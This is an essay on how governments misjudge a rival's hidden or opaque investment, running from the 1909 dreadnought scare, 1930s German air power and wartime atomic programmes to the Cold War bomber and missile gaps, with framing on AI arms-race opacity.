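# Misreading a rival's strength when investment is hidden, from the dreadnought race to AI

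## What can be hidden and how a rival's strength is misread

Governments and companies often have to judge a rival's strength and determination from investments they can only partly see. These judgements shape arms budgets, alliances, decisions about war and, more recently, policy on artificial intelligence. Some overestimate the rival and others underestimate it. In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had deployed only a handful. In the 1970s and 1980s Western governments missed most of a vast Soviet germ-weapons programme that broke a treaty Moscow had signed.

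In both cases the Soviet leadership knew something about its own strength that outsiders did not. Political scientists call this private information, and it does the most harm when its holder has a reason to mislead. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that under very broad conditions two rational states can find a settlement that both would prefer to a costly fight. He found essentially two mechanisms that could stop them from reaching it. One is that states have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

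### Investment, capability, intention and resolve

An estimate of a rival's strength usually mixes four separate judgements. Investment is what the rival spends or builds. Capability is what it can do now or will soon be able to do. Resolve is how much loss or risk it will accept to get its way. Intention is harder to define. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), took it to mean how a state expects to act in a wide range of future situations. He added that intentions are seldom specific plans, and that a government may not know what it would do. Spying cannot reveal what it would do in such cases, because the government has not yet decided.

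Suppose a country doubles its shipbuilding budget and a neighbour learns the exact figure. The neighbour still does not know whether the yards will turn out ten good frigates or three bad ones, because that depends on engineers, waste and time. If it later counts ten frigates in harbour, it does not know whether they will escort merchant ships or blockade a strait. If it obtains a genuine plan for the blockade, it does not know whether the government would persist after losing two ships. Reasoning backwards is no safer, because an efficient yard and a corrupt one can produce the same fleet on very different budgets, and a poor country may care more about the strait than a rich one does.

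The historical record also suggests that being good at one of these judgements does not make governments good at the others. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) reports the historian Ernest May's view that before the First World War governments read their adversaries' intentions better than their capabilities. Jervis judges that before the Second they did worse on intentions. Governments can also misjudge resolve even when they have thought hard about other factors. According to Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception*, American leaders in the 1960s took great care to make their threats against North Vietnam credible, but overlooked that the North would rather fight the long war they were threatening than concede.

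Artificial intelligence makes it harder to infer one of these judgements from another. The essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that systems which excel in controlled settings often fail against an adversary, so even a correct reading of technical performance may not reveal military strength. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines the inference from capability to intention. Foundation models are general-purpose AI models that users can adapt to many tasks, and they make it cheaper to turn civilian technology to military use. A foreign government that watches a rival train such a model learns little about how the rival intends to use it.

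### Concealment, opacity and bluff

Investment can escape an observer because it is concealed or because it is opaque. Concealed investment is spending or building that an actor deliberately hides, such as a factory under a mountain or a weapons budget under a false heading. Opaque investment is spending or building that outsiders cannot measure, whether or not anyone is hiding it. The skill of a software team is opaque because a visitor could walk through the office without learning how good the team is.

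Better spying or an inspection can uncover a concealed factory, but access alone may not reveal what opaque spending has bought. Concealment also implies that somebody had a reason to hide, so an observer who mistakes opacity for concealment will attribute to a rival a motive for hiding that it doesn't have.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) focuses mainly on how hard AI is to assess. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong, so different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technical complexity explains only part of this opacity, because states and companies also cultivate it on purpose. Its examples include Tesla's choice of driving software whose workings are hard to inspect, and the narrow terms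 on which the European Union's AI Act permits disclosure. These cases show that an investment that is already hard to assess can also be deliberately concealed. However, they concern customers, regulators and the public more than foreign intelligence services, so they are better evidence of a motive for secrecy than of how much a rival government fails to see.

Bluffing is the opposite of concealment. A bluffer exaggerates its strength, and may parade dummy missiles or announce a breakthrough that has not happened. Opacity makes bluffing easier because nobody can readily check the claim. It also makes honest claims less credible, because rivals cannot easily tell them from bluffs.

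### False alarms and missed programmes

A false alarm occurs when an observer concludes that a rival has a programme or lead that it does not have. A missed programme occurs when the observer fails to notice a programme or lead that the rival does have. With the same evidence, an observer can usually make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other.

An invented example shows why. An intelligence agency watches 100 foreign laboratories, of which 20 are working on weapons and 80 are harmless. It cannot look inside them, but it can count their suspicious purchases of equipment. Weapons laboratories tend to make more of these purchases, though some harmless ones make them too. The agency must decide how many purchases justify an alarm.

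| Purchases needed for an alarm | Weapons laboratories found | Missed programmes | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One or more | 18 | 2 | 40 |
| Two or more | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Three or more | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Each row of the table has fewer false alarms than the row above it but more missed programmes. An agency that wants fewer of both needs a different kind of evidence, such as a source inside the laboratories.

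Which row to choose depends on how much harm each error would do. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected programme is real, *M* the harm from missing it and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Acting on the suspicion does less harm on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If missing a programme would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the observer should act at any probability above 10 per cent, and close to that threshold it will be wrong about nine times in ten. Jervis made the same comparison in words when he wrote that leaders may decide that the danger of trusting a hostile state, weighted by the harm it would do, is greater than the danger of an unnecessary arms race. The arithmetic justifies a precaution but does not make the programme more likely to exist, and a government that forgets this will start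 to cite its precautions as evidence that the programme is real.

Jervis thought that leaders wrongly expected hostile acts more often than they were lulled by an aggressor. He based this on his impression of history, not a count, and his later work gives reasons to treat it with caution. He observed that scholars study conflict more than peaceful relations, so nobody knows how accurate perceptions are when nothing goes wrong. He also thought that only war reveals the true military balance, and that intentions may stay uncertain even after the archives open. A leader who puts the chance of aggression at nine in ten has not necessarily misjudged if the attack never comes.

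### Signals and the need for an audience

A rival often wants to show its strength or resolve rather than hide it, but has difficulty making others believe it. A signal is a statement or act meant to change what the other side believes. Words alone do little to persuade a rival, because a half-hearted government can announce its determination as easily as a committed one. A costly signal is an act that observers believe because an actor without the claimed strength or resolve would be unable or unwilling to take it.

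*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public threat that will bring them trouble at home if they back down. They sink costs when they spend money in advance that they cannot recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. Building weapons is the obvious sunk-cost signal in an arms race.

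Suppose a disputed island is worth 10 to a resolved government and 3 to an irresolute one, and a rival will give way once it is sure it faces the resolved kind. If the government spends 5 in advance and the rival gives way, a resolved government gains 5 overall, while an irresolute one loses 2. Only the resolved government has a reason to spend that much, so a rival that observes the spending can correctly conclude that the government is resolved. Spending only 2 would not show resolve, because an irresolute government would also come out ahead if the rival believed it.

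Experiments support this account fairly well. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) found that a low sunk cost made a threat no more credible than a costless one, while a high sunk cost made it much more credible. Quek also argued that Fearon's scheme was incomplete and added installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs fall due later whether or not anyone issues a challenge, as with the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are those the sender has already paid but can offset by carrying out the threat or promise. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It classed public commitments to test models as tying hands, and licensing and registration requirements for algorithms as sunk costs.

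Real military spending is a less clear signal of resolve than Fearon's model requires. In his games leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and he admitted it was a puzzle why this reasoning does not always hold in practice. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) offers a possible answer. Mobilisation costs money whatever the outcome, but it also raises the chance of winning a war, and bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects. The same holds for a fleet or a missile force. Its owner might have bought it to show resolve, to win a battle or for both reasons, so an observer trying to judge resolve from the purchase has to guess how much each reason mattered.

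All of this assumes that the rival sees the spending, and when investment is hidden, that assumption is the central difficulty. Jervis mentions at the start of his article on deterrence that behaviour must be perceived to influence anyone, but he sets the point aside as a matter of mere logic unless people are "totally blind". In the example of the island, a resolved government that spends 5 but conceals 3 of it has shown its rival only 2, which an irresolute government might also have spent, so the rival has no proof of its resolve. If the rival then presses its claim, the two may fight over an island that the rival would have given up had it seen the accounts. But publishing the accounts also tells the rival what to copy or counter. Between 1995 and 2020, theorists worked out formally when a state should prefer secrecy.

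Likewise, a sacrifice can reassure a rival government only if that government can observe it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) inverts Fearon's games for a competition over powerful AI. One state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to override the other's sovereignty, and tries to show that it would not use the lead in that way. It does so to avert a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

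### Jervis's account of misperception

Even observers who see the evidence may misread it. Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976, reissued with a long new preface in 2017), the standard treatment, argues that leaders' perceptions depart from reality in patterns regular enough to study. Much of the book's argument had already appeared in his 1968 article.

People tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and the belief is strong. Jervis drew on an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards with the colours reversed, such as red spades. Viewers took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and could at first mistake them for normal ones. Jervis would not call the habit irrational, since scientists also explain away stray results, and no theory would survive if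 every odd observation could overturn it. The habit can lead observers to see signs of a secret programme in an ordinary purchase if they expect one, or to find an innocent reason for a suspicious purchase if they don't. Beliefs are hardest to dislodge when the contrary evidence arrives bit by bit, as evidence about a hidden programme usually does.

Observers also see a rival as more unified and purposeful than it is. They know that bargaining, muddle and disobeyed instructions shape their own policies, but they see only the results of the other side's decisions and look for a plan behind them. Unconnected purchases by three ministries can then look like one programme. The same assumption of unity can hide a real programme when observers believe that the diplomats they deal with speak for the whole government, but nobody has told those diplomats about the programme.

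A government that plans no attack also tends to assume that others know this, so it reads their arming as aggression when they may be arming out of fear. This is an example of a broader habit that intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging, which is assuming that a rival sees the world as you do. Jervis found it hard to name even a mild international conflict in which both sides fully understood each other's views.

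Worst-case planning also makes false alarms more likely. Officials who are in doubt think it safer to treat the other state as hostile, and training may strengthen this tendency. In one study that Jervis cites, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Nobody could say which group was more accurate, but Jervis drew a parallel with professional diplomats, who would rarely mistake an aggressor for a peaceful state and would more often make the opposite mistake.

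Finally, the people who make the estimates have interests of their own. Jervis's example was the Central Intelligence Agency, whose leaders thought it impartial because it made no policy and owned no weapons. He replied that an agency whose special place in government depended on espionage would naturally interpret the world in a way that called for more espionage. His book warns more generally, as Domsalla notes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, that it is dangerous to let people with an interest in a policy judge how well it works. Jervis did not expect anyone to be unbiased, so he recommended building opposing biases into the process by appointing people to argue the unpopular reading of the evidence, preferably people who believed it. He conceded that this would take resources from other work and cause quarrels inside the government, and that misperception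 would remain possible.

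## 1909 to 1949: German battleships, German aircraft and the first atomic bombs

In 1909, the British Admiralty was alert to at least one of the biases that Jervis later described. When an arms manufacturer warned its officers about German gun factories, they noted that he stood to profit from the warning and looked for confirmation elsewhere. They found plenty, much of it accurate, but their forecast of the German fleet was still wrong by at least seven battleships.

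### The naval scare of 1909

HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain began building in 1905, was so much larger than earlier battleships that navies soon measured their strength in ships of its type. Britain aimed to have more of them than the next two strongest navies combined. Germany published its building timetable in its Fleet Laws, which led the British to expect that Germany would have no more than 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912.

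In the autumn of 1908 the German navy promised two shipyards contracts for large ships of the 1909 programme, months before the usual date and before parliament had voted the money. The historian Matthew Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces how the British Admiralty found out and how it interpreted the news.

British naval attachés had already been assessing Germany's shipbuilding capacity for years. Commander Philip Dumas toured the shipyards in 1906 and estimated they could build nine of the largest battleships and three battle cruisers in two years and nine months. Heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, so he also visited Krupp, the firm that supplied most of them, and saw two huge workshops under construction. Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, concluded that Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year.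 The Admiralty then put Britain's own maximum at six. Germany's capacity caused little alarm while it kept to its building timetable. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, told the House of Commons that the Admiralty had known of Krupp's expansion in the winter of 1907–8 but had seen no sign that Germany meant to build early (Hansard, 1909).

In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported the early contracts, and the new attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the story. Schichau, a shipbuilder in Danzig, refused to let Heath in, so Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who ran the gun and shipbuilding business of the British arms firm Vickers, went in his place. Schichau turned Dawson away too, so he walked out on the rough ice in front of the yard and saw from there that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of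 nickel, an ingredient of armour plate, for a half-year. The main British arms firms together used about that much in a year.

The Admiralty treated Dawson as an independent check on Heath. It had been warier of H. H. Mulliner, the manufacturer who had written to it about Krupp, because his company would gain from a larger British fleet. Dawson's company, Vickers, would gain too, and Seligmann can only presume that Dawson's naval background earned him more trust.

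The Admiralty inferred that German battleships started early would also be finished early. According to The Spectator's (1909) summary of McKenna's case to Parliament, Germany had ordered four battleships of the 1909 programme ahead of time, so it might have 17 dreadnoughts in April 1912 instead of 13. The Admiralty thought that if Germany did the same the next year, it could have 21, while Britain would have 18.

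At the end of March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the German naval office, admitted that he had promised two contracts early. He said he had wanted a better price, and that Schichau had started work to avoid dismissing its men. He expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date, and neither ship entered service early. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912 and did not reach 21 until after the First World War had begun.

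Seligmann attributes the error mainly to what the attachés could see. They rightly admired the workshops but knew little about the navy's cumbersome procurement, with its late design changes and failed inspections, or about the armour-plate monopoly, which seldom delivered on time. Despite their equipment, German yards needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship. These delays were hard to see but not deliberately hidden, and they mattered more to the forecast than the two contracts Germany had concealed.

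The Admiralty also had an innocent explanation. Dumas later claimed to have told it in August 1908 that the Germans were starting early to keep their shipyards busy during a slump. He may have exaggerated his own foresight, but Admiral Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, wrote almost exactly this to McKenna that month. By the winter the Admiralty had settled on a hostile explanation.

David Lloyd George, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip", and some historians have suspected the Admiralty of exploiting it to get more ships. Seligmann makes a good case that the officials believed it. McKenna had built his career on cutting military spending, and an internal naval handbook still repeated the claim of early contracts in 1913, when it could not help win a budget. Tirpitz had denied ordering ships early, so the officials no longer trusted him about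 when the ships would be finished. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote that what mattered was "what they can do when the need arises". It is defensible to plan a fleet around a rival's capacity, but capacity doesn't show how many ships the rival is building.

Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts that year, after ordering two the year before. The government first proposed four, with four more in reserve, while crowds chanted "We want eight and we won't wait". In July it decided to build the reserve ships too. A member of Parliament later pointed out that the prime minister had justified them solely by the possibility that Germany would have 17 ships, which Germany had since denied. He asked McKenna what had led to the decision, and McKenna replied that a complete answer would be too long for question time (Hansard, 1911). The Admiralty had also become more modest about what it knew.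 When it was asked in 1910 whether its own information confirmed the German completion dates, it answered, "We have to accept the official dates" (Hansard, 1910).

### German aircraft, from concealment to display

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force. During the 1920s the German army secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and the aircraft maker Junkers ran a factory near Moscow. At home, civil airlines kept crews and designers in practice. These efforts produced little fighting strength, so the secrecy hid Germany's weakness as well as its breach of the treaty. When Adolf Hitler took power in 1933, he told his generals that France, if it had real statesmen, would attack before Germany had rearmed. In January 1934 his air ministry adopted a plan for 3,715 aircraft by the end of 1935, and later raised the number to 4,021.

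The spending was partly visible. In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister soon to be prime minister again, answered a warning from Winston Churchill about German air power. Baldwin told the Commons that the German air budget had risen in two years from about 43 million to 210 million Reichsmarks (Hansard, 1934). Germany said the money would go to commercial airlines and passive air defence. Baldwin estimated that Germany had between 600 and 1,000 military aircraft and said that, as far as he knew, it had not yet formed them into service units.

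Churchill claimed that the German military air force was approaching equality with the British and would be at least as strong within a year. He said it would by then be substantially stronger if Germany's convertible civil aircraft were included. Baldwin replied that Germany had less than half of Britain's air strength in Europe, and that Britain would still have a margin of nearly 50 per cent a year later. He pointed out that his German figure included all military aircraft, whereas the British figure of 880 included only first-line aircraft, meaning those in fighting squadrons, without reserves.

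Baldwin's forecast also rested on British experience. A military pilot needed a year of flying training and a mechanic about three years, so a country that had gone years without an air force would need time to build an efficient one. The Royal Air Force would not have expanded faster than it could train people, and Baldwin was mirror-imaging when he expected Germany to be about as cautious.

In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force, and Hitler told Sir John Simon, the visiting British foreign secretary, that it had reached parity with Britain's. Simon confirmed to the Commons on 3 April that Hitler had made the claim, according to Hansard (1935). German officials later gave a figure of 800 to 850 first-line aircraft. That was more than the roughly 690 Britain had kept at home the previous November, but fewer than it had worldwide. Even if the German figure was accurate, whether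 Germany had reached parity depended on which British aircraft were counted.

The claim exaggerated what the force could do. Its squadrons were new, many of its bombers were converted Junkers airliners, and trainers made up a large share of the aircraft Germany was building. But the British government had no better information. Hansard's *Defence Policy* (1935) records Baldwin admitting in May that he had been "completely wrong" about the future rate of German production, though he still believed his November figure for the aircraft Germany then had. He had heard many rumours, but the only facts he could offer the House came from Hitler.

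Hitler had told Simon that his goal was parity with France, so Baldwin's government estimated the French first line at about 1,500 aircraft and made that number Britain's target. TIME's *GREAT BRITAIN* (1935) reported that the home-based force would grow from 580 aircraft to this size by March 1937.

*The Ultimate Enemy* (1985), by the historian Wesley Wark, is the main study of the British estimates and divides the years from 1933 to 1939 into four phases. At first, German secrecy hampered the collection of intelligence. A calmer interval followed in 1935 and 1936, then deep pessimism until the autumn of 1938, and finally misplaced confidence in the last year before the war. Part of the trouble was organisational. In an earlier chapter, *British Military and Economic Intelligence* (1984), Wark found that for most of the decade the chiefs of staff accumulated details from the three armed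 services and an industrial intelligence office without combining them into one picture.

In the pessimistic years the air staff planned for the worst case, a massive bombing attack that would break civilian morale and force a quick surrender. In 1937 government planners expected such an attack to kill 600,000 people in two months. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians during the entire Second World War. Much of the error came from overestimating how many people each ton of bombs would kill, and some from overestimating what German bombers could deliver. The German air force had told General Hellmuth Felmy to study a war against Britain, and in September 1938 he reported that the air force could not win a decisive air war with the means it had.

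Germany now tried to hide that weakness by showing off. In August 1938 it invited General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, to inspect its factories. His hosts flew a fast new Heinkel fighter past him and said it was in mass production, though only prototypes existed. Vuillemin went home convinced that his own force would not last two weeks. A month later, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. *The German Air Force* (1939), an article in an engineering journal, said that claims of German air superiority had helped to shape opinion at the time. It added that Germany treated the export of information about its air force as high treason, which made the claims very hard to check. Baldwin had warned in 1935 that partly raising the veil could be as dangerous as leaving it down, because people who glimpse one corner invent the rest.

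### The feared German bomb

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium atoms could split. Physicists in several countries soon realised that this might make a bomb possible. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, urging the United States to look into it. The letter gave little evidence about Germany. It said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. Like Krupp's nickel, the halt in uranium sales was consistent with a weapons programme but did not prove there was one.

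Still, the fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable. Germany had uranium, a strong chemical industry and some of the best physicists in the world. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only a small quantity of a rare form of uranium. They knew that scientists in Germany could make the same calculation.

Germany started a secret uranium project in 1939. In 1942 the army concluded that the project would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and the work shrank to modest research on reactors. That same year the United States put its own effort, the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. It eventually cost about two billion dollars and employed more than 100,000 people.

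The Allies knew that Germany was taking heavy water, a material useful in some reactors, from a plant in occupied Norway. Norwegian saboteurs wrecked the plant in February 1943, and American bombers attacked it that November. The heavy water was evidence of reactor research, but a bomb would also have required enormous factories, and nobody found any. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large-scale programme. Groves was unwilling to rely on that conclusion. He later wrote that, without positive knowledge to the contrary, he had to assume that Germany's ablest scientists were at work with the full support of its industry.

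To find out for certain how far Germany had got, the Americans created the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe. Its scientific head was the physicist Samuel Goudsmit. In Strasbourg in late November 1944, he found the papers of von Weizsäcker, whose post in Berlin had worried Einstein. They showed that Germany did not have a working reactor, let alone a bomb. The Americans had run their first reactor two years earlier. In April 1945 the mission reached Haigerloch, where the last German experiment, set up in a cave, had never sustained a chain reaction.

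On the way, the mission had learned that a German company had taken France's stock of thorium, a radioactive metal with possible nuclear uses. Goudsmit feared that the German project was further along than he had thought, but the company turned out to want the thorium for toothpaste, which it hoped to sell after the war.

German physicists made the opposite mistake and missed the American programme. In August 1945 the British were holding ten of them in a country house fitted with hidden microphones. When news of Hiroshima came, Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent of them, at first refused to believe that the Americans had built a uranium bomb. The physicists had thought they were ahead, and had taken the lack of news from America to mean that there was nothing to report.

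The Manhattan Project continued after the discovery at Strasbourg because Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, by then British prime minister, had agreed two months earlier that they might use the bomb against Japan. The plants were also close to producing enough material, and few officials wanted to abandon such an expensive effort just before it succeeded. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project out of fear of a German bomb, left in December 1944 when he heard that there wasn't one, but hardly anyone followed him.

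Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In 1954 he called signing the letter a great mistake, though he thought the danger from Germany partly justified it. He was probably too hard on himself. Nobody could have known in 1939 how the German project would end, and the letter at first led only to a committee and a small grant. British calculations in 1941 did more to start the full programme. Groves faced a harder choice at the end of 1944, when he knew that Germany had no bomb and continued the American programme anyway.

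### The Soviet test of 1949

After the war, American officials knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb, but not how far along it was. In 1946 American intelligence expected it to succeed between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

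Analysts had little direct evidence, so they reasoned from America's own experience and from what they thought of Soviet industry. The supply of uranium ore was a major factor in their estimates. Groves had thought that the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years, partly because he believed that the United States and Britain had secured most of the world's good ore. But Soviet troops had seized about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and the Soviet Union soon had mines working in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. It also had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for it at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Copying a proven design spared Soviet scientists many of the choices that had slowed the Americans. Several physicists who had worked on the American bomb had guessed about five years, which was much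 closer than Groves's estimate.

On 3 September an American aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust from the explosion. While specialists were still analysing it, the CIA issued a paper dated 20 September that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. President Truman announced the Soviet test three days later. The United States had built a good system for detecting an explosion but had no comparable way to follow the work leading up to one. The estimate's earliest date was less than a year off, but its probable date, the more natural one to plan around, was nearly four years off. The surprise strengthened the case for the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on it to continue.

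Moscow had claimed to know how to make a bomb. In November 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared that the secret of the atomic bomb had long ceased to exist. Many Americans thought he was bluffing, and they were right that the Soviet Union did not yet have a bomb. Once it had one, it kept quiet, and after Truman's announcement it falsely claimed to have had one since 1947.

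In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb in secret. He was right about them, but the same inference about Germany would have been wrong by then. Groves would not take the lack of evidence as a sign that Germany had no programme, while the German physicists held at Farm Hall had assumed from American silence that there was no American programme. Silence was consistent with either a secret programme or none, so each observer interpreted it according to what he already expected.

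In all four cases, the observer had a fair idea of some of the rival's resources but knew much less about how quickly the rival was turning them into weapons. The Admiralty treated Krupp's new workshops almost as if they were finished gun turrets, and Groves assumed that German scientists and industry were working on a bomb because they could have been. Baldwin and the CIA made the reverse error, assuming that a rival's apparent lack of trained crews or good ore would limit how fast it produced weapons.

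## 1955 to 1989: Soviet bombers, missiles, budgets and germ weapons

After being surprised by the first Soviet atomic bomb, American intelligence made the opposite error and predicted large Soviet bomber and missile forces years too early. The Soviet government barred foreigners from most of the country, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no spy with access to its missile programme. Analysts had to work from air shows, factory buildings, radar tracks and Soviet speeches.

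### The bomber gap

By 1954 the Soviet Union had a prototype jet bomber that might be able to reach the United States. The Americans called it the Bison. On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, American air attachés in Moscow counted ten Bisons flying past, then nine more, then another nine. According to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Air Force intelligence assumed that these 28 aircraft were about half the fleet, and so concluded that the Soviet Union had built about 56. In a widely repeated account, the first ten bombers circled out of sight and came back with eight others, which would mean there were only 18. Kaplan notes that some analysts later suspected a trick of this kind but never confirmed it.

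The air show seemed to support a calculation that analysts were already making about the Fili factory in Moscow, which built all the Bisons. They estimated its floor space from aerial photographs the Germans had taken during the Second World War, and worked out how many bombers an efficient manufacturer could build there. They applied the learning curve, a rule from American aircraft companies for how fast output grows as a factory gains experience. They assumed that Fili worked two shifts and that a second Soviet factory would soon open. On these assumptions, the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s.

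American targeting studies had separately found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 such bombers to destroy its presumed targets. The two figures seemed to confirm each other, although one depended on guesses about a factory and the other on a guess about Soviet aims. In 1956 the National Intelligence Estimate, the joint forecast of the American intelligence agencies, predicted 500 bombers within four or five years. At one point the Air Force predicted 600 to 800 Bisons.

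CIA economists found a flaw in the factory calculation. The Air Force had assumed that Fili built bombers in batches of ten, but the attachés' photographs showed tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when the factory had made each aircraft, and the dates left too little time for it to have built the missing ones. The economists concluded that the batches were of five, which halved the estimated output. The Air Force replied that the sample was small and that batches of ten fitted all the other evidence, though much of that evidence consisted of its own assumptions.

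In the summer of 1956 the U-2, a new high-altitude spy plane, began to photograph Soviet airfields. The CIA's history of the aircraft (1992) reports that the Air Force had credited the Soviet Union with almost 100 Bison bombers, but that July photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed none. President Eisenhower used this evidence to refuse the Air Force extra B-52 bombers, though the United States eventually built nearly 750 B-52s.

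The CIA's history treats the photographs as the end of the controversy, but Kaplan writes that the agencies kept arguing until the autumn of 1957. Secrecy probably explains much of the difference. Few analysts had permission to see the photographs, and the CIA kept U-2 information out of its own publications. When the CIA gave Congress lower Bison figures in November 1956 without explaining their source, some members suspected the White House had ordered the reduction to save money.

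### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October a version of the same rocket put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The United States had not yet successfully tested an ICBM or launched a satellite.

A month later the Gaither committee, a group of scientists, businessmen and former officials named after its first chairman, reported to Eisenhower. He had asked it to study shelters against nuclear attack, but it had broadened the question to whether the United States could deter one. It warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It recommended raising the first generation of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 by 1963 and spending about $44 billion more over five years,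 more than half of it on shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of this, but the report leaked in December and added to the alarm.

The committee did not know how weak the forecasts of Soviet missiles were. In November 1957 the intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it hurried. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence had simply replaced bombers with missiles in its forecasts and kept the number 500. After Sputnik, analysts could abandon the forecast of a huge bomber fleet but keep the belief behind it, that the Soviet Union wanted a force able to destroy America's.

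The agencies made an even more alarming forecast in a special estimate of December 1957. They expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought there could be 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Howard Stoertz, a CIA analyst who had worked on the estimates, judged this one the worst error in a 1968 review for the agency's director, which appears in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

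Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged such fears. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and that June a CIA paper treated the claim as fact. The boast was hard to dismiss because the Soviet Union did have a powerful rocket, but it was a poor weapon. Its crews could not keep it fuelled for long, and each launch site needed a huge amount of equipment. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of these rockets and wait for a better missile, a decision Khrushchev hid while he publicized the rocket's success.

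The Soviet Union could conceal its launch sites more easily than its test flights, which American radar could track from Turkey. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six ICBM tests. Colonel Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer who worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the real number must be much higher. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before entering service, so six tests could not support the predicted force of 100 missiles within a year or two. Lanphier was right that the two figures were inconsistent, but it was the forecast that was wrong. A search found nothing to support his claim of more tests, and the investigators suspected that his sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

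By August 1959 the count of Soviet missile tests had reached 25, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of missile experts advising the CIA had expected. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace. US intelligence agencies accepted this in the estimate they approved in February 1960, but they still forecast 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 because they expected the missile then being tested to enter service in large numbers. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, said the new figures were based on what the Soviet Union intended to build, whereas earlier ones were based on what it could build. Democratic senators suspected that the administration had changed the measure to make the missile gap disappear.

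### The dispute over the numbers

In August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a single forecast. The CIA predicted 400 Soviet missile launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. Each service's forecast favored its own budget, since more Soviet missiles would justify more Air Force bombers and missiles, while fewer would leave money for the Army and Navy. The low forecast was the closest to the truth, but other analysts distrusted it because the Army and Navy stood to gain from it. They also remembered that the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

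Although they disagreed, the Air Force and CIA forecasts both implied that the Soviet Union would be able to destroy most American bomber bases, by mid-1961 on the Air Force's figures and a few months later on the CIA's. Only the Army and Navy forecast implied no great danger.

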